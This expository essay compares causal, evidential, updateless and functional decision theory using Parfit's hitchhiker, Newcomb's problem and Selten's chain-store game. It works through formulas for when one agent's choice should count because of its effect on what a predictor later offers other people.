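# How to Weigh a Choice's Effect on What a Predictor Later Offers to Others

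## The decision and the three ways a later offer can depend on it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given her beliefs and values. Some of its best-known problems involve a predictor, someone or something that forecasts what a person will choose and uses the forecast to decide what to offer them. Philosophers usually ask what the agent should do for her own sake in a single encounter, but real predictors tend to deal with other people too. For example, a lender forecasts whether each applicant will repay, and one applicant's conduct may bear on the terms later applicants can get. The main theories of rational choice disagree about how an agent should take this into account.

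### A ride out of the desert

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and promises a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. The man cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once home, he would not pay, because paying would then be worse for him. He knows this and the stranger can tell, so the man spends the night in the desert. Parfit argued that the man cannot solve this by resolving to keep the promise, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

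Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, gave a version with higher stakes and specific figures. The traveller is dying, and she values rescue at $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine once they reach town. He can't enforce the deal, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The question is whether the traveller should pay once she is safely in town.

The driver only needs to be fairly good at reading faces. In Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent his life studying facial expressions and who, in the story, would rather not take anyone to small claims court. If rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, raising the chance of rescue by a tenth of a percentage point is worth the $1,000 payment.

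Suppose the driver crosses this desert often and will come upon other stranded travellers, but the woman he has just rescued will never be back. As she stands at the cash machine, she is already safe and has no future ride at stake, but what the driver will do for the people he finds next is still open. Those people are the later recipients, and the later offers are whatever he offers or refuses them.

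### Newcomb's problem and four ways to judge a choice

The hitchhiker problem belongs to a family descended from one that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that she would take both.

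If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. But the predictor has already acted by the time the agent chooses, so taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that these two arguments conflict as soon as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%.

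Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) judge an act by what it would cause. Leaving the $1,000 behind cannot cause money to appear in the opaque box, so they take both boxes. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) judge an act by how good it would be to learn that they had done it. Learning that they had taken only the opaque box would be very good news, because the box would then almost certainly be full, so they take only that box.

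Other theorists evaluate policies, which are rules that fix an action for every situation the agent might face. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she should follow the policy that looks best from a standpoint before her observations. The hitchhiker's policy might include paying once she sees that she is in town. From the desert, that rule looks worth the payment, and a follower of UDT does not reconsider it when she arrives.

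Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), which relies on logical dependence, the relation between two events that result from the same computation. They give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be nearly sure that the other will show the same result for that sum, although neither affects the other. (Their term "subjunctive dependence" covers both logical and causal dependence.) A follower of FDT chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever someone computes or models it, including in the predictor's head.

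MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, distinguishes three of these views by which correlations between an act and the rest of the world matter to the decision. Only causal correlations matter under CDT, all correlations matter under EDT, and under FDT the only ones that matter are the causal ones and those that run through the output of the agent's own algorithm.

### How one traveller's payment can bear on the next one's rescue

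A later offer can depend on the decision through an observed response, which is a change in later offers that occurs because the predictor sees the agent's choice and learns from it. Suppose the driver sees the hitchhiker walk past the cash machine without paying. He rescued her because he predicted that she would pay, so he learns that he misread her. He may trust the next stranded person a little less, or insist on a deposit, which someone dying in a desert is unlikely to have. Her choice affects these later offers through ordinary cause and effect. Because he expected her to pay, payment would teach him little, while a refusal surprises him and should change his later offers more. If he never finds out what she did, there is no observed response.

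Suppose the driver never learns whether she paid, or learns too late. She is to leave the $1,000 at a garage, which will settle with him after his last trip of the year, so nothing she does in town can reach him before he has dealt with the other travellers. But he questioned her at length in the desert, formed a picture of how a person like her thinks about a promise once it has stopped being useful to her, and wrote it up in a notebook that he consults whenever he finds somebody new. If the picture is accurate, it correctly shows whether she will pay. His offers to other people are then correlated with what she does in town, even though her act sends him no signal, and this would end if he lost the notebook. We can call this a modelled response, meaning that later offers depend on the predictor's model of the agent, whether or not the predictor ever sees the choice.

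By the time she reaches town, she knows he predicted that she would pay, because otherwise she would not be there. Unless the notebook records more than a yes or a no, she can learn little about it from her choice that she hasn't already learned from being rescued. The dependence is plain before the trip but hard to see from the cash machine, and UDT and FDT differ from EDT in large part over which standpoint she should choose from.

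A model also doesn't have to copy anybody's reasoning. MacAskill points out that a predictor could forecast from past behaviour, or from nationality if Scots tended to take one box and the English two. A driver who assumes that people from the hitchhiker's part of the country pay their debts has a model of her in some sense, but it doesn't resemble her deliberation at the cash machine. The theories differ on whether such a link should count.

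If the driver has no notebook either, he reads each traveller's face with no thought of the last one. The next traveller may still think much as this one does, perhaps because he grew up with the same maxims about promises or read the same books about rational choice. If she concludes that keeping the $1,000 is sensible, he would probably have concluded the same, and the driver will see that in his face and drive on. The connection here is the resemblance between the agent's reasoning and that of later recipients, which makes their predicted choices tend to match hers. The driver doesn't need to know anything about her, and the connection disappears if the next traveller thinks quite differently.

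Neal gives a way of putting a size on this kind of evidence. He works it out for two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, each of whom must decide separately whether to let a $1,000,000 payment to the other go through or to cancel it and take $1,000 for herself. Suppose that what Alice knows about people like the two of them amounts to having seen 2*a* of them in this position, half of whom let the payment through. She then puts the chance that Sue will do so at one half. If Alice lets her own payment through, she has one more case to go on, and the chance rises by

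1 / (4*a* + 2).

With ten earlier cases (*a* = 5), the rise is about 4.5 percentage points. With a thousand, it is about 0.05 points. If Alice already knew what share of such people let the payment through, and each person decided independently, her own choice would give her no evidence about Sue. The same calculation applies to a traveller wondering about the next traveller. Neal, who defends CDT, does not think the shift gives Alice any reason to be generous. He is measuring the evidence, and he and followers of EDT disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to act.

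If the driver were sharp-eyed, kept a notebook and met a run of like-minded travellers, the woman at the cash machine would have all of these connections to consider at once. Someone who knew only from the record that payments and later rescues went together could not tell which connection was responsible.

### Why the standard puzzles leave other people out

People who write decision puzzles normally rule this out, and Neal's list of conditions for a proper Newcomb problem is unusually explicit about it. Under his condition (l), participants value only money, and condition (m) narrows that to the money they get in a single episode. A participant therefore has no motive to influence what anyone predicts about her in a future episode or what another participant receives, and she does not care how rich the predictor is. Neal adds that this probably means nobody may play twice, and notes that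 J. L. Mackie, who considered repeated play in 1977, thought repetition was against the spirit of the problem.

Condition (m) restricts only the agent's motives. Her choice could have large consequences for other participants, as long as she doesn't care about them. Other authors instead stipulate facts that rule out such consequences. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) describes a predictor that tosses a coin and asks for $100 if it lands tails. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have paid $10,000 to anyone it predicted would hand over the $100 after tails. Nesov specifies that the agent's answer will change nothing else in reality and that she will never meet this predictor again. MacAskill goes further in a case he calls Bomb, in which the agent is the last person in the universe and knows that no one will ever predict her actions again.

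Neal's example of voting in a large election shows the reason for such stipulations. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan showed in 2007 that voting makes sense for people who care about their fellow citizens, even though a single vote is very unlikely to decide the result. The chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks in proportion to the number of voters, but the number of people who stand to benefit grows in the same proportion, so the expected benefit does not shrink as the electorate grows. Neal accepts this argument and then assumes selfish voters, because otherwise the case would be of no interest as a test of decision theories. Similarly, if the agent in Newcomb's problem could take one box for the sake of the next participant, her taking it would be no help in deciding whether she should act on what her choice causes or on what it is evidence for.

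When someone lifts the stipulation, paying often seems less puzzling. An entry on Nesov's case at LessWrong, an online forum, reports Yudkowsky's view that one should pay if the predictor keeps coming back, since paying improves one's chances of getting the $10,000 next time. The entry adds that CDT seems to lead to the same answer. One reader of Nesov's post remarked that paying is much less counterintuitive in a repeated game. Another, considering a far grislier version of the bargain, imagined a world full of people facing similar demands and found the thought of complying easier to bear. Reactions like this last one are a reason for some caution about intuitions in one-off cases, because those intuitions may come partly from ordinary life, where other people will nearly always face similar offers later.

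But the dispute goes away only where the later effect is an observed response. If a driver sees a refusal and hardens, the refusal caused that change, and a causal decision theorist can count it like any other consequence. The dispute remains where the later effect depends on a modelled response or on resemblance. The forecast in the notebook is as fixed as the contents of the opaque box, though the $1,000,000 would now go to a stranger.

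### How much the stranger counts

Whether the traveller's choice bears on later offers is one question. Whether she cares is another, and it needs a measure of its own. Let *w*, the weight on others, be the value she sets on a dollar's worth of benefit to another person. At *w* = 0 other people's gains are nothing to her, and at *w* = 1 they matter as much as her own. A later traveller's rescue, worth $1,000,000 to him, is worth $10,000 to her if *w* is 0.01. At *w* = 0.001 it is worth $1,000, so she would be just willing to give up her money to secure one rescue that would otherwise certainly not have happened. (The driver is another person too, and a traveller who counted his gain would find paying slightly cheaper. Leave that aside, as Neal does with the predictor's wealth.)

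A small *w* can therefore change the decision when the stakes for others are high. Neal observes that his argument does not require Alice to be wholly indifferent to Sue. She only has to care less about Sue's $1,000,000 than about an extra $1,000 for herself, which means her *w* is below 0.001. If her *w* is above 0.001, then under CDT too she should let the payment through, because her choice affects Sue directly and with certainty. The traveller's choice affects later offers indirectly and uncertainly, and the weaker that effect is, the larger her *w* must be to change her decision.

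None of the four approaches settles what *w* should be. Each describes how to pursue whatever the agent values, so a follower of CDT can be generous or selfish. A positive *w* also doesn't make an agent self-sacrificing in Parfit's sense. He distinguishes being self-interested from being selfish because the good of the people one loves can be part of one's own. A traveller whose *w* is zero can accept every connection between her payment and the next rescue and still consistently keep the $1,000. If the driver is giving up the desert route tomorrow and she knows it, there are no later recipients to pay for, even if her *w* is one.

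## Judging the single act by its effects or by the news it brings

A follower of CDT counts later rescues in favour of paying if her payment would cause them by making the driver readier to stop. Suppose that *N* more travellers will break down on his route, that her payment would raise each one's chance of rescue by *d*, and that a rescue is worth *V* to the person who gets it. On average, her payment then causes *N* × *d* extra rescues. If paying costs her *c*, and she puts a weight *w* on other people's benefits, she should pay when

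*w* × *N* × *d* × *V* > *c*.

If a rescue is worth $1,000,000 and the price is $1,000, paying is worthwhile only when *w* × *N* × *d* exceeds 0.001. A traveller who cares about strangers as much as about herself (*w* = 1) should therefore pay if doing so adds more than 0.001 to the expected number of rescues. If ten travellers are still to come, her payment only has to raise each one's chance of rescue by more than a hundredth of a percentage point.

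Causal decision theorists are strict about how to work out *d*. In a 1981 paper that Neal quotes, David Lewis had the agent consider the ways the things she cares about might depend causally on what she does, which he called dependency hypotheses. She gives each hypothesis a probability, works out how each act would turn out if that hypothesis were true, and averages the results for each act, weighted by those probabilities. Lewis thought it essential that she not revise the probabilities in light of her own act.

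Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 30% chance that the driver will find out whether she paid, and that if he does, her having paid will raise later travellers' chances by one percentage point. Then *d* is 0.3 points. The notebook adds nothing to this, because its contents are already fixed. The next traveller's resemblance to her adds nothing either, because what she does at the cash machine doesn't affect his character.

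*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an influential defence of this attitude by the philosopher James Joyce. Joyce argued that in Newcomb's problem the causal decision theorist makes the best of her situation, which includes whether the opaque box holds the money. The traveller likewise inherits the notebook, and giving up $1,000 cannot improve its contents, even if she regrets them.

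### A driver who keeps count

The size of *d* depends on how the driver learns. Suppose he is no judge of faces and goes by his record. He has driven *n* people into town, *k* of them paid, and he estimates the share of payers as

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession, the estimate that Bayes' theorem gives someone who started out thinking every possible share equally likely. He is in more of a hurry on some nights than on others, and his chance of stopping for a stranger equals his estimate.

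If the traveller pays, the estimate becomes (*k* + 2) / (*n* + 3), and if she refuses, it becomes (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 3). The difference is 1 / (*n* + 3), however many people paid before her. Suppose he has driven 97 people and 89 of them paid, so his estimate is 90/99, or 90.9%. Her payment would raise it to 91%, and her refusal would lower it to 90%. The difference that matters to her decision is the full percentage point between those two estimates.

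With ten travellers still to come, that gap amounts to a tenth of a rescue, so paying is worth *w* × $100,000 to her and she breaks even at *w* = 0.01. This assumes the driver learns nothing from those ten. If he learned from all of them, each new answer would slightly reduce the weight of hers, but the total would fall only to about *w* × $95,800.

The more people he has driven, the less one answer can do:

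| People driven so far | Gap made by one answer | Value of paying, with ten to come | Break-even *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 points | *w* × $1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 97 | 1 point | *w* × $100,000 | 0.01 |
| 997 | 0.1 points | *w* × $10,000 | 0.1 |
| 9,997 | 0.01 points | *w* × $1,000 | 1 |

However, a driver who has carried a thousand people probably works a busy road and may meet hundreds more travellers. If *N* grows in proportion to *n*, the value of paying stays roughly constant, much as the expected benefit of an altruistic vote does not shrink as the electorate grows.

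Many real predictors use a cut-off instead, like a lender who approves everyone above a certain score. A driver might, for example, always stop when his estimate is above 80% and never otherwise. After 97 cases, he will stop for our traveller only if at least 79 people have paid. If 89 have paid, her refusal leaves his estimate at 90%, and the next traveller still gets a ride. Her choice affects the next traveller only if exactly 79 have paid, because her payment would then put the estimate at 81% and her refusal would put it at 80%, which is not enough.

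With this driver, one answer therefore usually changes nothing but occasionally changes a great deal. If she knew that the record stood at 79, and we ignore later answers, all ten rescues would depend on her and she would break even at *w* = 0.0001. If she knew only that he had stopped for her, and thought the 19 possible records equally likely, she would have one chance in 19 of being decisive. That chance is worth about *w* × $526,000, more than she could achieve with the driver who adjusts smoothly. A refusal that takes him below the cut-off is also hard to undo, because he then stops picking people up and gets no new answers of his own to correct him.

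### When the players meet again

We have assumed so far that the traveller will never need another ride. If she does need one, some of the later rescues are her own, and they count in full even if *w* is zero.

The same holds in Newcomb's problem. In "Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation" (1977), Mackie cut the larger prize from a million dollars to $10,000. With his figures, a selfish player who expects to return should leave the $1,000 behind if doing so raises the expected number of full boxes over all her later visits by more than 0.1. Some of the appeal of taking one box may come from imagining a game that repeats. In "Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas" (2005), Christoph Schmidt-Petri argued that a player should take one box if the game repeats indefinitely and both if it happens once, and that Nozick's original description leaves unclear which game he meant.

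It matters that the repetition is indefinite. The economist Reinhard Selten showed why in 1978 with a puzzle about a company that has a shop in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. A rival who stays out gets 1 and the company gets 5. If the rival opens, the company can share the market, which gives them 2 each, or start a price war, which gives them both nothing. In the last town there are no later rivals to deter, so the company will share, and the last rival, who can work this out, will open whatever happened before. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore deters nobody, so the company will share there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. This rules out the commonsense plan of starting a price war or two early on to frighten off the rest. All 20 rivals open and the company earns 40. It would have earned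 100 if it could have kept them all out.

The same thing can happen in the desert. Suppose everyone knows that the driver will make exactly 20 trips, that every traveller follows CDT, and that their only reason to pay is to help later travellers. The twentieth traveller has nobody to help, so she would not pay, and the driver leaves her there whatever the nineteenth did. The nineteenth traveller's payment would therefore help nobody, so he would not pay either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier traveller, so the driver rescues no one, even if each of the 20 cares about the others as much as about himself.

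This reasoning requires the driver to be certain what the last traveller would do. If there is a nine in ten chance of another trip after each one, there is no known last traveller to reason back from, and each traveller can expect nine more to follow.

Doubt about people's motives can have a similar effect even when everyone knows which trip is the last. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) changes Selten's game so that the rivals see a small chance that the company prefers price wars. An ordinary company then has a reason to fight in the early towns, because sharing would reveal that it is ordinary.

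With Selten's payoffs, a rival does best to stay out if he thinks a price war more likely than not. In the last town, he will think so only if he puts the chance that the company is war-loving above one half. In the town before it, a chance above one quarter is enough, because an ordinary company will sometimes fight there to appear war-loving, and the threshold halves again with each earlier town. The first of 20 rivals therefore stays out if he puts the chance above about one in a million. If all the rivals start by putting the chance at 1%, the first 14 stay out.

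In the desert case, a traveller who keeps promises for their own sake is like the war-loving company. If the driver is unsure how common such travellers are, each payment is some evidence that they are common, so a traveller without such scruples has a reason to add to that evidence by paying. The driver who keeps count is unsure in this way because he does not know what share of people pay.

Rosenthal had reached a related view of Selten's game through different reasoning. He held that each player in a finite game where everyone can see every move should treat it as a one-person decision problem. The player should assign a subjective probability to each later choice, whoever makes it, and work back from the end. A follower of CDT can do this without assuming that the driver or the later travellers are perfectly rational.

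But Selten's company collects the profits from all 20 towns itself, so it has good reason to build a reputation if it can. In the desert, each traveller pays for a reputation that belongs to travellers in general and benefits only those who come later. A tenth of a rescue is worth $100,000 to someone who expects to be rescued, but only $100 to a traveller whose *w* is 0.001. Travellers like her will let a valuable reputation decay even though they each know its value.

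### Neal's case for counting nothing else

Neal thinks that an agent should count only what her act causes, and he argues for this by describing a predictor without fantastic powers. Such a predictor could sort people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and forecast that each person will do what most people in the same category have done. Neal argues that once we picture this predictor in detail, it is clear that an agent should take both boxes.

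He starts from a case that, as far as he knows, everyone agrees on. Susan believes that smoking does not cause cancer but that a certain lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. She would enjoy smoking whether or not she had cancer. Smoking would be bad news about her health but would do her no harm, so she should smoke.

From there he moves to what he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. It fills every participant's opaque box if more than half of the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves every opaque box empty. Participants know, say, that the share of one-boxers is either 70% or 30%, but not which. Suppose that one of them thinks the two equally likely and sees herself as typical. By Bayes' theorem, if she takes one box she should put the chance that it is full at

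(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

The chance that the opaque box holds $1,000,000 is 0.7 if she takes only that box and 0.3 if she takes both. The evidential expected value is therefore $700,000 for taking one box and $301,000 for taking both. But everyone's opaque box holds the same amount, so each person who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than each person who takes one.

In the desert case, suppose the driver reads faces well but learns nothing from one trip to the next, and consider only the travellers on his road. Some of those he rescues pay, and others keep their money. The travellers who come after payers are much like those who come after non-payers, so the driver rescues them about as often, and the payers have lost $1,000 each without improving later travellers' chances. Paying would go along with more rescues of later travellers only if we compared different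 roads, some with mostly honest travellers and some with mostly dishonest ones.

Neal makes much the same point about Alice and Sue, the two embezzlers. Their situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma, meaning that each does better by cancelling the other's payment whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cancels than if both do. Lewis argued in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem, because each person serves as a rough simulation of the other. Neal disagrees, because Sue's choice would predict the choice of any other embezzler of her type equally well. If we paired such people at random, the generous ones would end up $1,000 poorer on average. If we paired them within groups, some more generous than others, the generous ones might do better on average, but only because they were more likely to come from a generous group. Alice has no control over which group she comes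 from, so Neal thinks she should still take the $1,000. He attributes the remaining discomfort to a moral objection to her complete selfishness.

He treats voting in the same way. Suppose a referendum passes only if more than half of all eligible people vote yes. A selfish supporter who sees herself as typical may take her own decision to vote as some evidence that other supporters will turn out. That evidence can be a reason to vote under EDT, but not under CDT.

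Neal then changes the example so that voting is bad news for the voter. A liberal voter knows that she is tolerant and conscientious, and that most conscientious people are conservative. She thinks her decision about voting is a sign only of what other conscientious people will do. If she votes, she should expect more votes for her opponents. Under EDT, she should stay at home for that reason, which Neal finds bizarre. A follower of CDT might also stay at home, but only because voting is a nuisance and one vote is unlikely to matter.

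He allows one exception to his case against taking one box. He believes a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating the agent's thoughts. On a functionalist view, anything that functions as a mind is a mind, so the simulated person would be conscious and could not tell that she was simulated. The agent should then give herself an even chance of being the simulation, whose choice does cause the predictor to fill the box. Taking one box is then equally likely to lose her $1,000 or gain her $1,000,000, an average gain of $499,500, so a follower of CDT should take one box.

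We can apply this to a driver who runs one such simulation of our traveller to decide about one later traveller. Our traveller is equally likely to be the real woman, who would lose $1,000 by paying, or the simulation, whose decision to pay would get the later traveller rescued. She should pay if her *w* is above 0.001. If the driver relied on a few lines in a notebook instead, our traveller would have no such reason to pay, because she would have no doubt that she was the real woman.

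Oesterheld and Conitzer mainly aim to show that this way of choosing can lose money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so he loses 25 cents on average. But before he takes his own choice into account, he must think that at least one box has an even chance or better of holding $3. By causal reasoning, that box is worth at least $1.50, so he should buy it. Joyce's defence that the chooser is making the best of a poor situation is less reassuring here, because the best thing this buyer could do is leave.

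A supporter of CDT might reply that the buyer could toss a coin to make himself unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that he will want to toss it only if he is indifferent between the boxes, and that a seller who sees the coin can empty both. They also note that such cases give others an incentive to seek out followers of CDT and make them the offer, so a buyer's way of choosing can attract worse offers. Their objection doesn't change the calculations for the drivers who keep count, because there the payment does change later offers. But it makes it harder to be confident that only such changes should count.

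### What paying is evidence of

Under EDT, the value of paying is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is given that the traveller pays and everything else she knows. At the cash machine, she knows that she is in town. Her rescue is therefore certain whether or not she pays, so paying brings no news of it. If her *w* is zero, she keeps the $1,000 under EDT, just as she does under CDT. Neal notes that supporters of both theories widely agree, for a similar reason, that an agent should take both boxes if she can see what is in them.

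But she does not yet know how later travellers will fare. Suppose that the driver keeps no record, judges people by their faces and will never learn whether she paid, but that she has a record of her own. A motoring club has told her how 97 people from her part of the country behaved once they were safe, and she uses Laplace's rule to estimate what share of such people pay. Ten more of them will break down on this road. Her own conduct adds a ninety-eighth case, so her estimate of the chance that any one of the ten would pay is one percentage point higher if she pays than if she doesn't. The driver judges 99% of people correctly, so he rescues 99% of those who would pay and 1% of those who would not. The one-point difference in each person's chance of paying therefore becomes a 0.98-point difference in their chance of rescue. Over ten people, that is 0.098 of a rescue, worth *w* × $98,000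 to her, and she should pay if her *w* is above about 0.0102.

The causal calculation for the driver with 97 cases gave almost the same figure, because in both calculations her answer is one case among about a hundred. But that driver used her answer to decide whom to pick up, whereas here only she learns anything from it. To a follower of CDT, *d* is now zero, so paying would waste money at any *w*.

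The driver is nearly always right and he expected her to pay, so by the time she reaches town she should be fairly sure that she will, and should already have raised her estimate of other people accordingly. The difference between learning that she paid and learning that she did not is still a full point, but most of it now lies in how bad the news of a refusal would be, because she already expects to pay.

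Under EDT, a notebook matters only if it records more than the driver's yes, which she already knows from being rescued. If he grades people from doubtful to certain, her payment is some evidence that he gave her a good grade, and so that he will make better offers to the people he judges by her example.

The evidential break-even condition thus has the same form as the causal one, with *e* in place of *d*. Here *e* is a later traveller's chance of rescue given that the present traveller pays, minus that chance given that she refuses. If the driver also learned from her answer, that would raise *e* too. As Neal's voter shows, *e* can be negative. A traveller who thought that payment was typical of people the driver instinctively distrusts could have an evidential reason to refuse.

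### Whether she already knows what her choice would show

Defenders of EDT usually use the tickle defence to explain why it does not stop Susan from smoking. The lesion presumably works by giving people a desire to smoke. Susan can feel that desire (the "tickle"), so she already knows that she probably has the lesion. Whether she then smokes gives her no further evidence about it, so she may as well enjoy a cigarette.

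The same argument can remove much of the evidence in the desert case. The traveller and the next ten people may share an upbringing that makes them uncomfortable about breaking a promise. If so, she can notice her own discomfort before she decides. Her record gained its ninety-eighth case when she noticed it, and she learns nothing more about people raised as she was by paying or refusing. Then *e* is zero, and she should keep the money under both EDT and CDT.

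Arif Ahmed, who defended EDT at length in a 2014 book, accepts this answer for Susan but not for every Prisoner's Dilemma. In a passage that Neal quotes, he supposes that two people deliberate by the same chancy mechanism. One of them may know all her beliefs, desires and passing inclinations and still not know what she will decide until she decides. Her decision is then new evidence about the other person, because a similar process is producing his. If the traveller and the next ten people think through a promise in similar ways, she can learn something about them from her conclusion that she could not learn from her initial feelings.

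Neal finds it odd that Ahmed allows this here but calls it absurd that the lesion might work by changing people's decision rules. He describes a case in which it does. Everyone wants to smoke and knows the medical facts, but people with the lesion tend to use a rule such as CDT, which leads them to smoke, and people without the lesion tend not to use such a rule. No tickle reveals the lesion in advance, so according to EDT, Susan should not smoke. Neal thinks that she still should. Ellery Eells, another proponent of the tickle defence, had argued that a common cause cannot affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that this would require everyone to have settled correctly which rule is rational, and that the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows how far people are from doing so.

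How far the tickle defence reduces *e* therefore depends on what the traveller has in common with the others and how well she knows herself. Suppose nine-tenths of the evidence comes from inclinations she has already noticed, and the rest from how her deliberation ends. Then *e* falls from 0.98 points to 0.098, and her break-even *w* rises from about 0.01 to about 0.1. This large change depends on a fact about herself that she may find difficult to judge.

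### People who reason alike

Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, makes a fuller case for treating one's own reasoning as evidence about other people's. He adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1983 called cooperation on these grounds superrationality. Twenty people who cannot communicate, and who each care only about their own money, receive the same letter. Anyone who answers C gives $2 to each of the other 19, while anyone who answers D gets $5. The letter also says that the organiser chose them all because they think alike about strange problems like this one.

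A person gets $5 more by answering D than by answering C, whatever the others do. But if all 20 answer D they get $5 each, and if all 20 answer C they get $38 each. Oesterheld first asks the reader to imagine that the other 19 are exact copies of her in identical circumstances. If they are deterministic, they must all give the same answer, so she is choosing between $38 and $5 and should answer C. He then makes the copies gradually less alike. One has forgotten a childhood memory and another is better at basketball, but such differences hardly affect how they reason about which letter to choose, and C still looks right. As the differences grow, her answer becomes weaker evidence about theirs, but it may still be some evidence. On the evidential view, C is the better answer if choosing it over D is evidence that raises the probability of each other person answering C by more than 5/38, or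 about 13 percentage points.

In this game the benefit comes back to the person who cooperates, so she can have a reason to cooperate even if her *w* is zero. But the driver has already rescued the traveller at the cash machine. The next person gets the ride if he reasons as she does and would pay, so her resemblance to him can give her a reason to pay only if she cares about him.

Oesterheld argues that an agent who acts for a particular reason learns nothing about people who don't know or care about that reason. A traveller who pays because she thinks promises should be kept has some evidence about others who think the same. If she pays because she has worked out *e* and multiplied it by *N*, she has evidence only about travellers who do the same calculation, and they must be rare. Suppose one later traveller in a hundred reasons that way, and her decision perfectly predicts what each of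 them would do. With ten travellers to come and a driver who is right 99% of the time, that comes to 0.098 of a rescue, the same as she got from a gap of one point across all ten.

He also explains why she can't make an exception of herself. A participant called Dennis would do best if everyone cooperated except him. But whatever leads Dennis to this idea would lead Dana to think that everyone should cooperate except her. Similarly, if a traveller decides that people in general ought to pay but that her own case is special, her decision is evidence that later travellers will think their cases are special too.

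He answers cases like Susan's partly with the tickle defence and partly by claiming that logic connects people who reason alike, but not a lesion and a cigarette. FDT develops this second view further. Under EDT both connections are just correlations, so a supporter must rely on the tickle defence to tell them apart.

Most of Oesterheld's paper concerns a universe so large that even slight resemblances add up. If an agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate, she can expect ten million more to do so. He doubts that the argument often matters between people on Earth, where we usually have better evidence about what others will do than our own choice provides. The same doubt applies to the desert, since a traveller who knew the driver's rescue rate for the past ten years would learn very little about the next ten travellers from her own choice at the cash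 machine.

Oesterheld illustrates how such knowledge can hurt with a story about a postal worker. A participant in the letter game is about to post her C when the postal worker tells her that he has become almost perfect at predicting the answers, and that 18 of the other 19 people will answer D. Her own answer is now no evidence about theirs, so she changes it and takes the $5. He told everyone much the same, and nearly all of them did as she did, so they all did worse than if he had said nothing. They would have had the same reason to switch if he had told them that everyone else was cooperating.

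## Choosing a policy for every offer

If the players in Oesterheld's letter game had all followed the rule "answer C, whatever anyone tells you about the others", the postal worker's news would not have left them worse off. Some theorists conclude that an agent should assess such rules directly and follow the best one, even if another act looks better when the time comes to choose. The traveller would ask which rule for dealing with drivers and cash machines serves her best, and she would pay if that rule requires it.

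### Dispositions, plans and policies

David Gauthier defended a view of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared straightforward maximizers, who break an agreement whenever doing so would benefit them, with constrained maximizers, who keep an agreement that benefits everyone in it as long as they expect the others to keep it too. If people can tell to some extent whom they are dealing with, they will welcome constrained maximizers into beneficial agreements and exclude straightforward maximizers. Gauthier's general test, which Greene (2018) quotes in *Success-First Decision Theories*, is that a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other.

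In his 1990 theory of resolute choice, Edward McClennen argued that an agent who foresees that she will be tempted to abandon a plan can resolve to follow it, and later follow it because she resolved to. She need not give up on the plan at once, as Parfit's stranded man does. A resolute traveller would promise the driver $1,000 and regard the matter as settled when she reached the cash machine. Parfit thought this impossible for someone who knows that she will not pay. But the traveller knows that she will not pay only if she is sure that a rational person would reconsider in town, which McClennen disputed.

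Greene calls these "success-first" theories and defends them by comparing decision theory with drug testing, in which an experimenter varies one thing and observes the effects. If we vary only the agent's act in Newcomb's problem, the prediction stays fixed and taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. But the prediction changes if we vary the theory by which she decides, and agents whose theory recommends one box tend to leave with $1,000,000. Greene thinks the two sides disagree about what to vary, and that someone who reasons only about causes can still favour taking one box. He argues that the predictor rewards people whom it expects to take one box, whatever theory leads them to do so, in reply to supporters of CDT who sometimes say that it rewards irrational people.

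Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that an agent who chooses among policies can always pick the policy of doing whatever looks best given her latest observations. She can therefore act just as an agent who decides case by case would, and she can also follow some policies that such an agent can't. Judged from the point at which she chooses, her best policy is never worse than deciding case by case, and it is sometimes much better.

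### The sum over possible worlds

The theory now called UDT began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai treated the agent as a decision algorithm and each possible world as a program that runs the algorithm at certain points. If the algorithm answered some input differently, every world that runs it on that input would turn out differently, and so would any world in which a predictor works out the answer in advance. The agent should give the answer that makes these worlds go best overall, weighting each by how likely it was before any input arrived.

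To state the rule generally, let *P*(*i*) be the prior probability of a possible world *i*, and let *U*(*i*, π) be how good that world would be, by the agent's own values, if she followed the policy π. She should choose the policy with the highest value of

EU(π) = Σᵢ *P*(*i*) × *U*(*i*, π).

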